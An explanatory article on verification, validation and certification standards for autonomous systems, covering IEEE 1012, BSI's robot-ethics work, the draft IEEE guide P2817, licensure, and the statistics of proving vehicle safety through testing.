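# Verification and Validation Standards for Autonomous Systems: IEEE and BSI Committee Work and the UK Research Network

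## Verification, validation, certification and the bodies that write standards

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them with little or no human intervention, in an environment that nobody can fully predict. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but autonomous vehicles also work in the air, under the sea and in space. Before people rely on such a system, someone has to establish that it meets its stated requirements (verification) and that it does what people need where it will be used (validation).

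Standards bodies publish documents on how to do verification and validation. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes standards that engineers use worldwide. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body. Committees at both organisations have spent roughly the last decade writing documents for machines that choose their own actions, which most existing standards were not written to cover. Over the same period, a network of UK researchers has worked on how to verify these machines, partly through mathematical proof.

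### The basic terms

A hospital might use a robot to carry medicines. The robot finds its own route, calls the lift and steers around beds, trolleys and people. Its developer has written a requirement that it must stop at least half a metre short of anyone in its path.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specified requirements. A developer can send a robot towards volunteers in a mock corridor, run thousands of simulated encounters, or use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property.

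The robot could meet its requirement and still serve its users badly. On a busy ward somebody is nearly always within half a metre of it, so it would stand still and the medicines would arrive late. Validation should catch this problem. The UK Verification and Validation Network, the research network just mentioned, describes validation as confirming that the final system behaves as intended in its target environment, often with outside parties in mind. In the hospital those would include the pharmacists who ordered the robot and the visitors who have to walk around it.

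The 2004 edition of IEEE's general standard on verification and validation, however, defines validation in two ways (IEEE, 2005). It describes verification as building the software correctly and validation as, among other things, solving the right problem. It also includes an older definition of validation, from a 1990 glossary, as evaluating a system against its specified requirements, which is close to what verification means. A supplier who reports that a robot "passed validation" could therefore mean that it solves the right problem or that it meets its specified requirements.

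Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work of producing that confidence. As defined in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard numbered 15026-1, assurance is always about a claim, which must be a true-or-false statement with limits. "The robot is safe" does not qualify, because it is stated without limits. "On the ground-floor corridors, during its first year, the robot will strike a person less than once in 100,000 hours of operation" comes much closer, because it specifies a property, a bound on it, a period and a set of conditions. The definition also requires limits on the claim's uncertainty, so the developer would still have to add how sure anyone needs to be of that figure.

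The remaining three terms, regulation, standard and certification, concern authority. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define regulations as rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets so that people design and operate systems safely. For the hospital, these include the safety law that obliges it to protect staff and patients from the equipment it uses. Such law tends to be general. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to show compliance. The robot's maker might use ISO 13482, an international standard with safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Certification is a decision by an independent body that the robot complies with given rules or standards. Fisher and colleagues call this a legal rather than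 scientific assessment. The certifier examines evidence produced mostly by other people and decides whether it satisfies the rules. A hospital that buys a certified robot knows that the robot complied with a particular document, but it still needs validation to know whether the robot will be useful on the ward.

### Autonomy and automation

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for the roadmap working group of an IEEE technical committee on verifying autonomous systems, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how predictable they are. It classes a robot on a car assembly line as automated, even though nobody steers it and its software may be quite sophisticated. People strictly control the robot's surroundings and the conditions it can meet, so engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions.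 An autonomous system makes its own decisions in surroundings too complex for engineers to predict everything it will do.

Leahy and colleagues point out that a system need not be particularly intelligent to be autonomous, since quite simple machines can behave in complicated ways when they interact with a complicated environment. This seems to mean that the same machine can be automated in one setting and autonomous in another. The delivery robot is automated when it is fixed to a fenced track between the pharmacy and one storeroom, but it becomes autonomous when it can move freely around the wards, even if its software is unchanged. Much of the evidence its developer gathered on the track is then no longer sufficient.

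Leahy and colleagues concede that autonomy has no universally agreed definition. Fisher and colleagues focus instead on the absence of human supervision and control, and they describe seven levels of autonomy, from none to full. They also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A delivery robot that finds its own way but goes only where a porter sends it can have a high level of autonomy over a narrow scope. A robot that also decides which ward to serve first has a wider scope, for which its designers may have to accept more human involvement.

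### How IEEE makes a standard

Work on an IEEE standard begins with a project authorisation request (PAR), in which a group sets out what it wants to write and why. A committee of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) examines the request and advises the association's Standards Board whether to approve it. A working group then drafts the text. In some groups the members are individual experts, while in others they are companies, universities or government bodies with one vote each, and three are enough to form a group (IEEE SA, 2022). According to the same overview, drafting can take from six months to more than three years, and the ballot a further six months to more than a year.

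The people who vote in the ballot need not have taken part in the drafting. IEEE (2023) sets the threshold at 75% approval, and even above it the group has to consider every negative vote that comes with a comment. The draft then goes to a review committee, RevCom, and from there to the Standards Board. According to IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval*, RevCom checks whether the group followed the process and leaves judgement of the technical content to the voters. IEEE does not test or verify the information in its standards either. An IEEE number on a document is therefore good evidence that a broad group of interested people agreed on it, but weaker evidence that the method inside works, so readers have to look for that evidence separately.

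The IEEE P1076 Working Group's *Operating Procedures* normally allow a project 48 months from PAR to board approval. Many projects take longer. The current edition of IEEE's general verification and validation standard received its PAR in May 2018 and board approval six and a half years later, in November 2024. IEEE published it in August 2025. IEEE moves a published standard to inactive status after ten years if nobody has revised it.

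IEEE issues three types of document, and IEEE SA's guidance for a *Working Group Chair* begins with choosing between them. A standard contains mandatory requirements, marked by the word "shall". A recommended practice uses "should" to set out what IEEE prefers, and a guide uses "may" to offer possible approaches. The title usually shows the type. For example, the projects that IEEE SA (2024) listed as approved on one day in September 2024 included a "Standard for" simulation testing of the planning and control software in self-driving cars and a "Guide for" blockchain data transfer. The type determines how meaningful a claim of conformity is, because a robot can fail a standard that contains the sentence "the robot shall stop half a metre short of a person" but cannot fail a guide in which designers "may consider" stopping distances.

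### How BSI works

BSI works through technical committees, which assign narrower fields to subcommittees. Its robotics committee, AMT/10, has a subcommittee, AMT/10/1, that deals with the ethics of robots and autonomous systems. According to BSI's *Ethics for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, AMT/10/1 handles "UK creation and input to standards" in that field.

Standards that BSI creates itself are called British Standards and carry the prefix BS. A project passes from proposal to drafting, then to public comment, resolution of the comments, approval and publication. This takes time because BSI committees aim for consensus, meaning that no important interested party maintains an objection. The subcommittee's own British Standard is BS 8611, on the ethical design of robots. BSI published the present edition on 27 March 2023 and withdrew the 2016 edition the same day. BS 8611 is a guide in the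 sense above, so it gives advice and sets no requirements that a product could fail.

BSI has two quicker formats. A PAS, originally short for "publicly available specification", starts with a sponsor, often a government department or a company, that pays for the work. BSI assembles a steering group, consults the public and can publish in about a year. A BSI Flex document is quicker still, because BSI publishes an early version, collects comments and issues new versions as the subject develops. Both formats suit technologies that change quickly, but they reflect a narrower or more provisional agreement than a full British Standard, so a buyer who sees "BSI" on the cover should check which kind of document it is.

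"Input" refers to international work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop their standards through technical committees in which national bodies take part, and BSI is the UK's national body. A British engineer who wants to change a draft ISO robot standard would normally go through the BSI committee that follows it, which settles the UK's comments and vote. IEEE has no national delegations, so the same engineer could join an IEEE working group directly. However, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee cooperated with a committee of the IEEE Computer Society to prepare the assurance vocabulary quoted earlier, which carries all three organizations' names.

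### IEEE 1012, the general standard

Several of the definitions above come from IEEE 1012, the standard for system, software and hardware verification and validation. IEEE (2025) lists 1012-2024 as the active edition, replacing the 2016 edition. The first edition, from 1986, covered only plans for checking software. IEEE added systems to the title in 2012 and hardware in 2016. The current edition has 309 pages.

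It is a process standard, which lists the tasks a project must carry out at each stage from purchase to retirement, with the inputs and outputs of each task. It does not set performance limits such as stopping distances. During design, for example, the 2004 edition calls for traceability, interface and hazard analyses, along with test plans, so that checking runs alongside development.

How much checking a component needs depends on its integrity level, which grades how important it is that the component works properly. The table gives the four levels from the 2004 edition, with added examples for the delivery robot. The 2024 edition also bases its minimum tasks on a four-level scheme.

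| Level | Consequence if the component does not work correctly | Mitigation | Possible example in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave, such as loss of life or of the system | None possible | Braking software, if nothing else can stop the robot |
| 3 | Serious, such as permanent injury | Partial to complete | The same software, with a separate bumper switch that cuts the motor |
| 2 | Minor | Complete | Lift-calling software, where a porter can press the button |
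| 1 | Negligible | Not required | The chime on arrival |

In a hazard analysis at level 4, the team might consider failures module by module and document them formally, while at level 3 it may look only at significant failures and record them informally in a design review. Software takes the level of its highest-rated component, so one level 4 component puts all of the robot's software at level 4. A design change can lower a level, as the first two rows of the table suggest, and the people doing the verification may recommend such a change. A project may use a different scheme of levels if it maps that scheme to the standard's minimum tasks.

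The 2004 edition also describes independent verification and validation, which is done by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. In later comments on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft framework for managing AI risk, IEEE recommended IEEE 1012 as a model for matching the intensity of checking, including independent checking, to the harm a system could do.

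IEEE 1012 is a natural baseline for a committee writing standards for autonomous systems. It covers almost any kind of system, so the committee can take the general process as given. Leahy and colleagues do roughly that, citing it as the existing guidance on process and addressing only the difficulties that autonomy adds. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards offered little or no guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. In the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, IEEE warns that meeting the criteria does not automatically prevent adverse consequences, including loss of life.

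### When a standard binds

IEEE calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary", and British Standards are voluntary too. A standard becomes binding when somebody with authority over the project requires it. The hospital could write IEEE 1012 into its purchase contract, for example, and a robot maker who then skipped the hazard analysis would be in breach.

Legislators and regulators can do the same for a whole industry, with varying force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorsed IEEE 1012-2004, with some exceptions, as an acceptable way to show that software in reactor safety systems meets the commission's rules. Plant operators may use other methods instead of an endorsed standard, but they must comply with any standard that the regulator has written into its regulations. A regulator may also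 keep endorsing an edition after it has been replaced. In February 2026 the commission's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* still listed the 2013 guide as the latest version. By then IEEE had replaced the 2004 text three times, and the commission's staff had concluded in December 2023 that the guide needed revising.

Most developers of autonomous systems seem to work without any such obligation, or at least without obtaining a certificate. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of people who build these systems, found that only 24% of the systems had been certified, according to 41 respondents. Verification and validation were common. Of the 36 respondents who answered a separate question, 83% had verified and validated performance and 78% correctness. These samples are small, so the figures give only a rough picture. The 24% may also be too high, because some respondents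 said they had certified against an internal standard, which counts as certification in the sense used here only if an outside body made the decision.

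## Why autonomous systems are hard to verify

IEEE 1012 specifies which checks to carry out and when, but those checks may not work on a machine that chooses its own actions. In November 2024, Leahy and colleagues argued that existing practice falls short in several places and listed the research they think would help. They present this as the consensus of a group from industry, academia and government. Their case depends on reasoning, as they report no experiments.

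The later journal version, *Open-world verification* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), softens one sentence of the abstract. It describes verification as "a key process" for establishing confidence in a system, rather than the process, which leaves room for other sources of confidence, such as validation. The contents page for the Proceedings of the IEEE, *November 2025* (2025), lists the article as a "Point of View".

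### Requirements, a model and a method

According to Leahy and colleagues, verification needs requirements, a method such as testing or proof, and, for most complex systems, a model of the system. This can work well for a lift, where the requirement might be that the doors never open while the lift is moving. A simple model has ten floors, doors that are open or shut, a lift that is rising, falling or still, and one call button per floor. That gives 61,440 possible states (10 × 2 × 3 × 2¹⁰). Model checking, an automatic search through all the states a model can reach, can cover this many in moments.

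The hospital delivery robot is much harder to verify. Its requirement would be something like "behave reasonably around people". A manager can expect a new porter to understand that, but the robot's developer has to spell out what it means on wards full of patients, visitors and cleaners who never agreed to work with a robot. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. Leahy and colleagues want standards for writing down ethical, legal and social expectations and translating them into statements that engineers can verify. They warn that existing specification languages may be unable to express some of these properties, and that others may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case.

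The methods are also limited, because nobody can test every situation that might arise on a ward and some familiar measures of thorough testing lose their meaning. Developers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. But the robot's route planner may be a short program whose behaviour depends mostly on a map, so tests could run every line and still miss a door that the map puts in the wrong place. Leahy and colleagues therefore ask for an equivalent of code coverage for models, along with new techniques for verifying planners and the software that diagnoses faults. In *Verification of autonomous systems* (2024), several of the same researchers add that verification is keeping these systems in the laboratory because nobody can explain why they fail.

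### Events that nobody foresaw

Leahy and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to uncertainty, especially uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Engineers can model chance. If they know that a fire door is shut a tenth of the time, they can include that figure and prove properties of the model. But if nobody expected the hospital to install glass doors, which the robot's laser scanner may not detect, the model will not include them. A proof about the model is still correct, but the hospital cannot use it to judge whether the robot will hit a glass door.

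Autonomous systems are hardest to verify when they operate in an environment their designers did not plan for, when that environment changes over time, or when the system itself changes it. The last case is easy to overlook. For example, people who learn that a robot always gives way may start stepping in front of it, which they did not do when its developer tested it.

Perception can also fail in unexpected ways. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and wrongly infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. It also points out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, though a simple error rate would count both equally.

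Developers can foresee a difficulty in general terms and still be caught out by it. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's crash figures. Waymo surely expected its cars to encounter construction sites on freeways. The federal crash data showed no Phoenix incidents connected with freeway construction, so the company seems to have acted before the problem caused a crash there.

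An autonomous system usually also keeps its own model of its surroundings and acts on it. Leahy and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify that such a model matches the world. They want methods to distinguish a system outside its intended operating conditions from one whose model misrepresents those conditions. A robot can slow down if its model shows that the floor is wet, but has no reason to if the model wrongly shows a dry floor. Runtime monitors, which watch a running system for violations, solve only part of this problem. A monitor can report that a vehicle is braking less sharply than it should, but something else has to decide whether to brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

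Leahy and colleagues also suggest that a system should track its own verification so it can warn users when changes have weakened the evidence. More ambitiously, it might run new simulations and update the evidence itself. They admit somebody would then have to verify the part that does the updating.

### Duties that depend on the system's decisions

The other root difficulty is context, which Leahy and colleagues use to mean the legal, ethical and social circumstances in which a system acts as well as the physical ones. Computer systems have always had to be legal and ethical, but engineers traditionally treated these duties as non-functional requirements, meaning qualities of the whole system such as privacy or robustness, and dealt with them at design time. When the delivery robot ran on a fenced track, its designers could protect patients' privacy by pointing the camera at the floor.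 A robot that moves freely around the wards has to look around, so privacy now depends on where it decides to go and what it records.

Leahy and colleagues conclude that engineers must turn non-functional requirements into functional ones, which state what the system does in given circumstances. For example, "the robot respects patients' privacy" is too vague to test, so engineers could replace it with "the robot does not enter a bay with a drawn curtain unless a nurse has authorised it". A tester can check this requirement in an afternoon, and a developer might even prove that it holds for a model of the robot's decision rules.

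However, the translation loses some of the original meaning. The curtain rule does not protect a patient whom a nurse is examining with the curtain open, and it could delay urgent medicine while the robot waits for permission. The developer therefore has to check the translation as well as the robot, and Leahy and colleagues list this as a separate research problem.

Healthcare also shows that context includes more than physical surroundings. After correctly detecting that a patient needs treatment, a system may have to decide how to explain this, how far to encourage the patient to take part, and whether to involve someone else to help obtain consent. A model containing only beds, doors and vital signs cannot represent those choices, so it cannot be used to verify that the system makes them well.

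### Stopping ten feet from a pedestrian

Even a requirement about physical behaviour can be hard to define precisely. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must stop at least ten feet away if it sees a pedestrian. The vehicle has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and then brake. The word "pedestrian" means something different at each stage: a pattern in camera or laser data for perception, a true-or-false belief for the decision, and a point on the road for braking.

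The stages depend on each other, so an engineer has to know about the brakes and the weather to write the requirement for the camera. A car travelling at 20 mph covers about 4.5 metres if it takes half a second to react, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about another 8 metres. Stopping ten feet short of the pedestrian adds about 3 metres, so perception has to detect the pedestrian from at least about 15.5 metres away. If a wet road cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, that distance rises to about 21 metres.

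The developer might verify each stage separately, with a test on labelled images, a proof about the decision rules and braking trials on a track. These would produce a percentage, a logical guarantee and a distance, and it is not obvious how to combine them into a claim about the car. The proof might establish that the software always chooses to stop when it believes a pedestrian is ahead, but that would still be true if the camera missed the pedestrian. A car that never recognises anybody would satisfy the literal requirement, which applies only "if you see a pedestrian". Dropping that condition does not help much, since no car can stop ten feet from somebody who steps out five feet in front of it.

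Leahy and colleagues think that verification may be feasible at any one of these levels and that the hard part is reasoning across them. They call for advances in such reasoning but do not propose a method.

### One accident per million hours

Leahy and colleagues also give an example of a safety requirement for a whole system: fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. The obvious way to check this is to drive the vehicles and count accidents.

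Suppose that accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If the true rate were one per million hours, this probability would fall to 5% when

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours.

An accident-free record of that length supports the requirement with 95% confidence, meaning that a system that violated the requirement would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. A fleet of 100 vehicles running continuously accumulates 876,000 hours a year, so it would need about 3.4 years to complete the record.

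In practice the test would take longer, because only daylight hours count. Daylight averages about twelve hours a day over a year, which doubles the wait to 6.8 years. Even a good system, with half the permitted accident rate, would have a 78% chance of failing the test by having at least one accident in 3.0 million hours. A developer could plan from the start to tolerate one accident, but would then need about 4.7 million hours. The developer also has to define what counts as an accident. According to *Data*, the change in speed was less than one mile per hour in 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix.

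The assumptions behind the formula are fairly strong. The rate may not be constant, because winter brings low sun and wet roads. Accidents may not be independent either, since all 100 vehicles run the same software and a single flaw could affect them on the same foggy morning. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) similarly calls independence between successive decisions by one vehicle's software approximate at best. It also finds that records without enough detail, such as whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

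Software updates also make verification harder. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the software version the claim covers. If the developer updates the software every three months and restarts the count each time, 100 vehicles running continuously collect only 219,000 hours per version. Even with no accidents, that shows only that the accident rate is below about 14 per million hours. The developer would need nearly 1,400 vehicles to finish the test between updates.

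Restarting from zero after every update may be too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The evidence from 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replaced about 120 summer ones. Winter evidence therefore counted for much less than summer evidence, and even this saving depends on the assessor's confidence being justified. The example keeps the software fixed, and the extension to updates is still future work.

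Kalra and Paddock (2016) argued in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of autonomous vehicles before their release, because existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. One of their calculations called for 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 vehicles about 400 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 vehicles and calculated that 100,000 vehicles, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would need 14 years.

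Waymo's fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 vehicles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the previous three months. That is close to the 275 million miles that *Certified Control* (2021) says are needed to show, with 95% confidence, a lower fatality rate than human drivers. The same formula gives this figure for a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

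Reaching 275 million miles would not be conclusive, because the formula assumes no fatal crashes and unchanged software. *Data* mentions one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and was then hit by another car. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The evidence on more frequent events is already good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by a US insurers' research institute, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. In Austin, however, the study found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, so the average may not hold in a new city.

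All of this evidence comes from vehicles already on public roads. Leahy and colleagues object to relying on it for verification because it means operating unverified systems for a long time while the data accumulate. They instead recommend breaking the requirement down into reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system, as engineers do for conventional systems.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 hours on the highway. The vehicle meets the overall requirement if it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 of these situations, and about 3,000 simulated situations without a failure would show that with 95% confidence. A developer could run them before any vehicle reaches the road. The result depends on how accurately the developer estimates the frequency of dangerous situations and how closely the simulations match real ones, so it is still subject to uncertainty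 about the environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends still using road data, but combining them with evidence from design and verification, which can reduce the number of miles required.

### Problems shared with other complex software

A software engineer might object that little of this is new. Vague requirements and unrealistic models have caused trouble in all kinds of software projects, and the accident calculation would be the same for a railway signal. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) compares reliability claims about coins, software, image classifiers, vehicles and language models, and finds that all hold only under certain conditions. Even an estimate of how often a coin lands heads holds only if the coin stays the same.

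Farrell and colleagues partly concede the point. They accept that many of the issues they discuss also apply to conventional systems and that some match long-standing engineering practice, but argue that these issues become more pressing when systems make decisions with little or no human oversight. Three of Leahy's co-authors took part in the workshop behind the report, so the concession comes from people who largely share the Grand Challenges view.

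The lack of human oversight changes what has to be verified, as well as how difficult verification is. The designers of a conventional system can leave unforeseen events to its operator. A hospital trolley needs no requirement about grieving relatives in a corridor, because the porter pushing it will know to wait or go round. If a robot replaces the porter, that judgement has to be built into the software, and someone has to specify and verify it. The same applies to the porter's legal and ethical duties. If the robot also learns from experience, its behaviour may change after verification without anyone issuing an update.

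The difficulty of verification depends on the setting. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the system will encounter. A hospital can partly do the same by restricting its robot to service corridors at night. For daytime wards, the developer could start by following a porter for a week and writing down every decision the porter makes, since most will never have appeared in a specification.

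## A verification process fitted to the system: the draft IEEE guide P2817

A developer who has written down a porter's decisions still has to choose how to check that a robot makes them well. IEEE 1012 prescribes a minimum set of tasks for each integrity level. An IEEE working group is drafting P2817, "Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems", which instead helps developers design their own verification process to suit their system and the time, money and tools they have. The P marks a project that IEEE has not yet published.

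Teams with different resources could use the guide and would end up with different processes. The developer of the hospital robot might have a simulator, a mock corridor and six months, while a university group with a prototype underwater vehicle might have two students and a lake to test in.

### How the draft came about

The project grew out of a research group that first met at the US Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014. According to Robotistry's *Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group Meeting*, a report on the group's website, the participants originally wanted to know whether mathematics could make the huge number of possible states of a robot and its surroundings manageable. They produced a list of open research problems instead. In the 2019 slides *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Signe Redfield counted 26 of these problems and reported that new ones, including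 deep learning, were arriving faster than researchers could solve the old ones.

At a meeting in 2018 the group tried to assemble the available tools into a coherent process. According to Robotistry, this produced a "conceptual model" for verification processes. In 2019 the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set up a technical committee on the subject, according to *Verification of autonomous systems*, a 2022 profile of the committee. Redfield was one of its founding co-chairs and also chairs the working group that is writing the guide.

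IEEE SA's official project page, *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, dates the PAR to 26 September 2024, but the project is older. According to IEEE SA (2024), IEEE approved a modification of an existing PAR that day. Minutes from IEEE SA (2024) show that its New Standards Committee backed an extension to the end of 2025 a month later, and IEEE SA (2025) recommended another, to 31 December 2026. Since a PAR normally lasts four years, the original probably dates from about 2020. *Verification of autonomous systems*, a June 2026 magazine column by Redfield and four co-authors, is consistent with that date, describing the draft as "approaching completion" after six years.

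The drafters hoped to finish in 2026. Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) wrote in *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, a paper for that May's ERAS robotics conference in Zagreb, that IEEE would publish the guide that year. In late August, however, the project page still listed an active PAR and no published standard. An IEEE ballot usually takes at least six months, so publication by December would require a ballot already well advanced. IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) contains no request to extend or withdraw the project, but both earlier extensions were approved in October, so the group could still have requested another after that meeting. Unless IEEE SA lists a published edition, P2817 is best treated as a draft.

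### What the guide covers

IEEE has described the guide's scope in two ways. AI Standards Hub's online catalogue of AI standards reproduces the older description, from 2022, in its entry *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*. In that version, the guide helps users define a process "based on their available resources", documents best practices, and offers a conceptual model, techniques, methodologies and types of tool.

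According to the 2022 text, the guide would contain templates, which are example processes built from different sets of techniques, and criteria for choosing between them. A user would pick the closest template and adapt it. The guide would also list the types of tool that belong in any verification toolbox, such as tools that measure how completely a set of tests covers the system. It would apply to everything from the simplest components to the parts that learn or make decisions, and to the training data. The systems could be robots or "immobots", which are machines that act without moving around, such as a building that runs its own heating.

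The current description on IEEE SA's page has less about templates and tools than the older scope did, though both may well remain in the draft. It refers to the user's needs as well as resources, and adds several subjects.

One is how to develop a specification. Participants at the 2014 meeting agreed that engineers spend too little time specifying behaviour, and discussed a robot sent to the shop for a gallon of milk. Fetching the milk is an explicit task, which the owner will remember to ask for. The robot also has implicit tasks, such as crossing the road, which depends on the route, and not running people over, which always applies. If the specification covered only fetching the milk, the robot could pass verification and still be dangerous.

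The current scope also includes fault management, which detects and responds to failures, and runtime assurance, which keeps a system within safe limits while it operates. Developers often add these components because they cannot fully verify the rest of the system, but the components can also fail or interfere with the system they protect. A separate standard, IEEE 7009, covers failing safely in more detail.

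The last addition is evidence for licensure, certification and assurance. This widens the guide's audience, because certifiers need to see test records that a developer looking only for faults could discard once the faults are fixed. Redfield and her co-authors describe a guide for many kinds of stakeholder at any stage of a system's life. They say it covers open challenges as well as recommended practices, which should help users recognise problems that nobody has a good method for yet.

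Arab and colleagues present the guide's definitions and types of guidance to help readers decide whether it is relevant to them. The group wrote some early definitions in 2014, meant only for internal discussion. It defined autonomy as the freedom to do something that the operator may not have done, and considered the system to have worked if it completed the mission. It also distinguished users, who control a system without understanding how it makes decisions, from operators, who do understand. A user who invents a task that the designers never envisaged becomes an operator for that task, perhaps without the necessary understanding. Evidence gathered for the designers' tasks may not apply to the new one.

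### The approach applied to an inspection drone

Suppose a small firm builds a drone that photographs the steel girders under road bridges and looks for cracks. The drone chooses its own route and viewpoints. The first two columns of the table come from IEEE's two descriptions of the guide. The drone examples, the order of the steps and all the figures that follow are illustrative.

| Activity | Where IEEE describes it | Illustration for the drone |
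|---|---|---|
| Fit the process to needs and resources | Current scope; the 2022 scope mentions only resources | Two engineers have a simulator and one week at a closed bridge |
| Develop the specification | Current scope | "Stay at least 2 metres from the structure" |
| Verify components | Current scope | Measure the distance sensor's error on wet steel |
| Verify training data | 2022 purpose statement | Check that the crack detector's training photographs include rust and shadow |
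| Verify the whole system | Current scope | Fly repeated approaches to a girder |
| Integrate fault management and runtime assurance | Current scope | Cut the radio signal while the drone is under the deck |
| Provide evidence for licensure, certification or assurance | Current scope | Give the bridge owner the flight records |

To write the specification, the engineers could use three questions from Redfield's slides about a robot picking up a cup: can it do the right thing, does it do the right thing, and what is the right thing? The drone has to be physically able to hold its position in a gust, and it has to choose the girders that need attention. Somebody also has to decide whether it should photograph girders at all if the bridge owner is more worried about the bearings. The 2014 report gives an example of a goal that people tend to leave unstated, "it doesn't count if the data doesn't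 make it back". Without that goal in the specification, a drone could meet its stated goal of inspecting the bridge even if it then fell in the river and its data was lost.

The engineers could use model checking to verify the decision to return home. A small model might have five flight modes, ten battery levels and three yes-or-no facts: whether the radio signal is present, whether the wind alarm is on and whether the drone is under the deck. A search of its 400 states might reveal a fault that neither component has on its own. Climbing to a safe height and flying home is a sensible response to a lost signal in an open field, but under a bridge it takes the drone into the deck.

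The 2-metre limit has to be tested in flight, because keeping to it depends on sensors, wind and motors. If the firm wants 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 100 breaks the limit, it needs about 300 approaches without a violation, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours in the air. If the week at the bridge allows only five hours, or 60 approaches, a test with no violations would show only that the rate is below about one in 20 at the same confidence, assuming the approaches are independent and typical of later flights.

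The firm could run the remaining approaches in its simulator, if it can show that simulated gusts resemble the ones at the bridge. It could put a light cage around the propellers, so that touching a girder does little harm and a higher rate of contact becomes tolerable. Or it could decide that 60 approaches are enough. A process fitted to available resources seems to allow all three, but with the third, the firm would be basing the drone's safety requirement on its budget.

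### Licensure

A firm with limited evidence could also ask for limited permission. In 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation that works for the government, proposed a form of this idea, licensure, as a basis for testing and verifying autonomous systems. Under licensure, a system receives permissions step by step as evidence about it accumulates.

The 2014 meeting had discussed a similar idea and compared it to pilot training. A pilot starts with general skills and qualifies separately for more demanding flying. Similarly, an autonomous system could move gradually from general competence to specific expertise. One of the research problems the participants listed was how to certify autonomous systems the way people certify humans or animals.

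The drone's first licence might cover flights beside a closed bridge in light wind, with a pilot ready to take over. After 60 good approaches, the bridge owner could allow flights under the deck. Flights above live traffic might need all 300 approaches, a successful test of the lost-signal response and a record of how often the pilot intervened. The firm can start work earlier than under a single pass-or-fail decision, and early mistakes happen where they do the least damage.

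Licensure also bases permission on evidence when people might otherwise rely on their impressions. The 2014 report describes, anecdotally, how people who distrust a robot can see it work safely in a restricted setting and within minutes wander around in front of it. A bridge owner who has watched three smooth flights may come to trust a drone just as quickly.

The comparison with people is imperfect, however. An examiner can license a driver after less than an hour on the road because humans who can handle a roundabout usually have many other abilities, such as recognising a child on a bicycle. Nobody can assume that of a machine. One of the open problems on Redfield's list is how to design tests so that passing them indicates a more general capability. Without such tests, each new permission needs evidence from conditions close to those it covers. For example, flights beside the bridge provide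 little evidence about flights under it, where satellite positioning may fail.

Software updates complicate a licence just as they complicate an accident record. One question on Redfield's list is whether anyone can prove, without repeating the whole verification, that a patch has introduced no new ways to fail. Until that question is answered, a licence arguably has to apply to only one version of the software.

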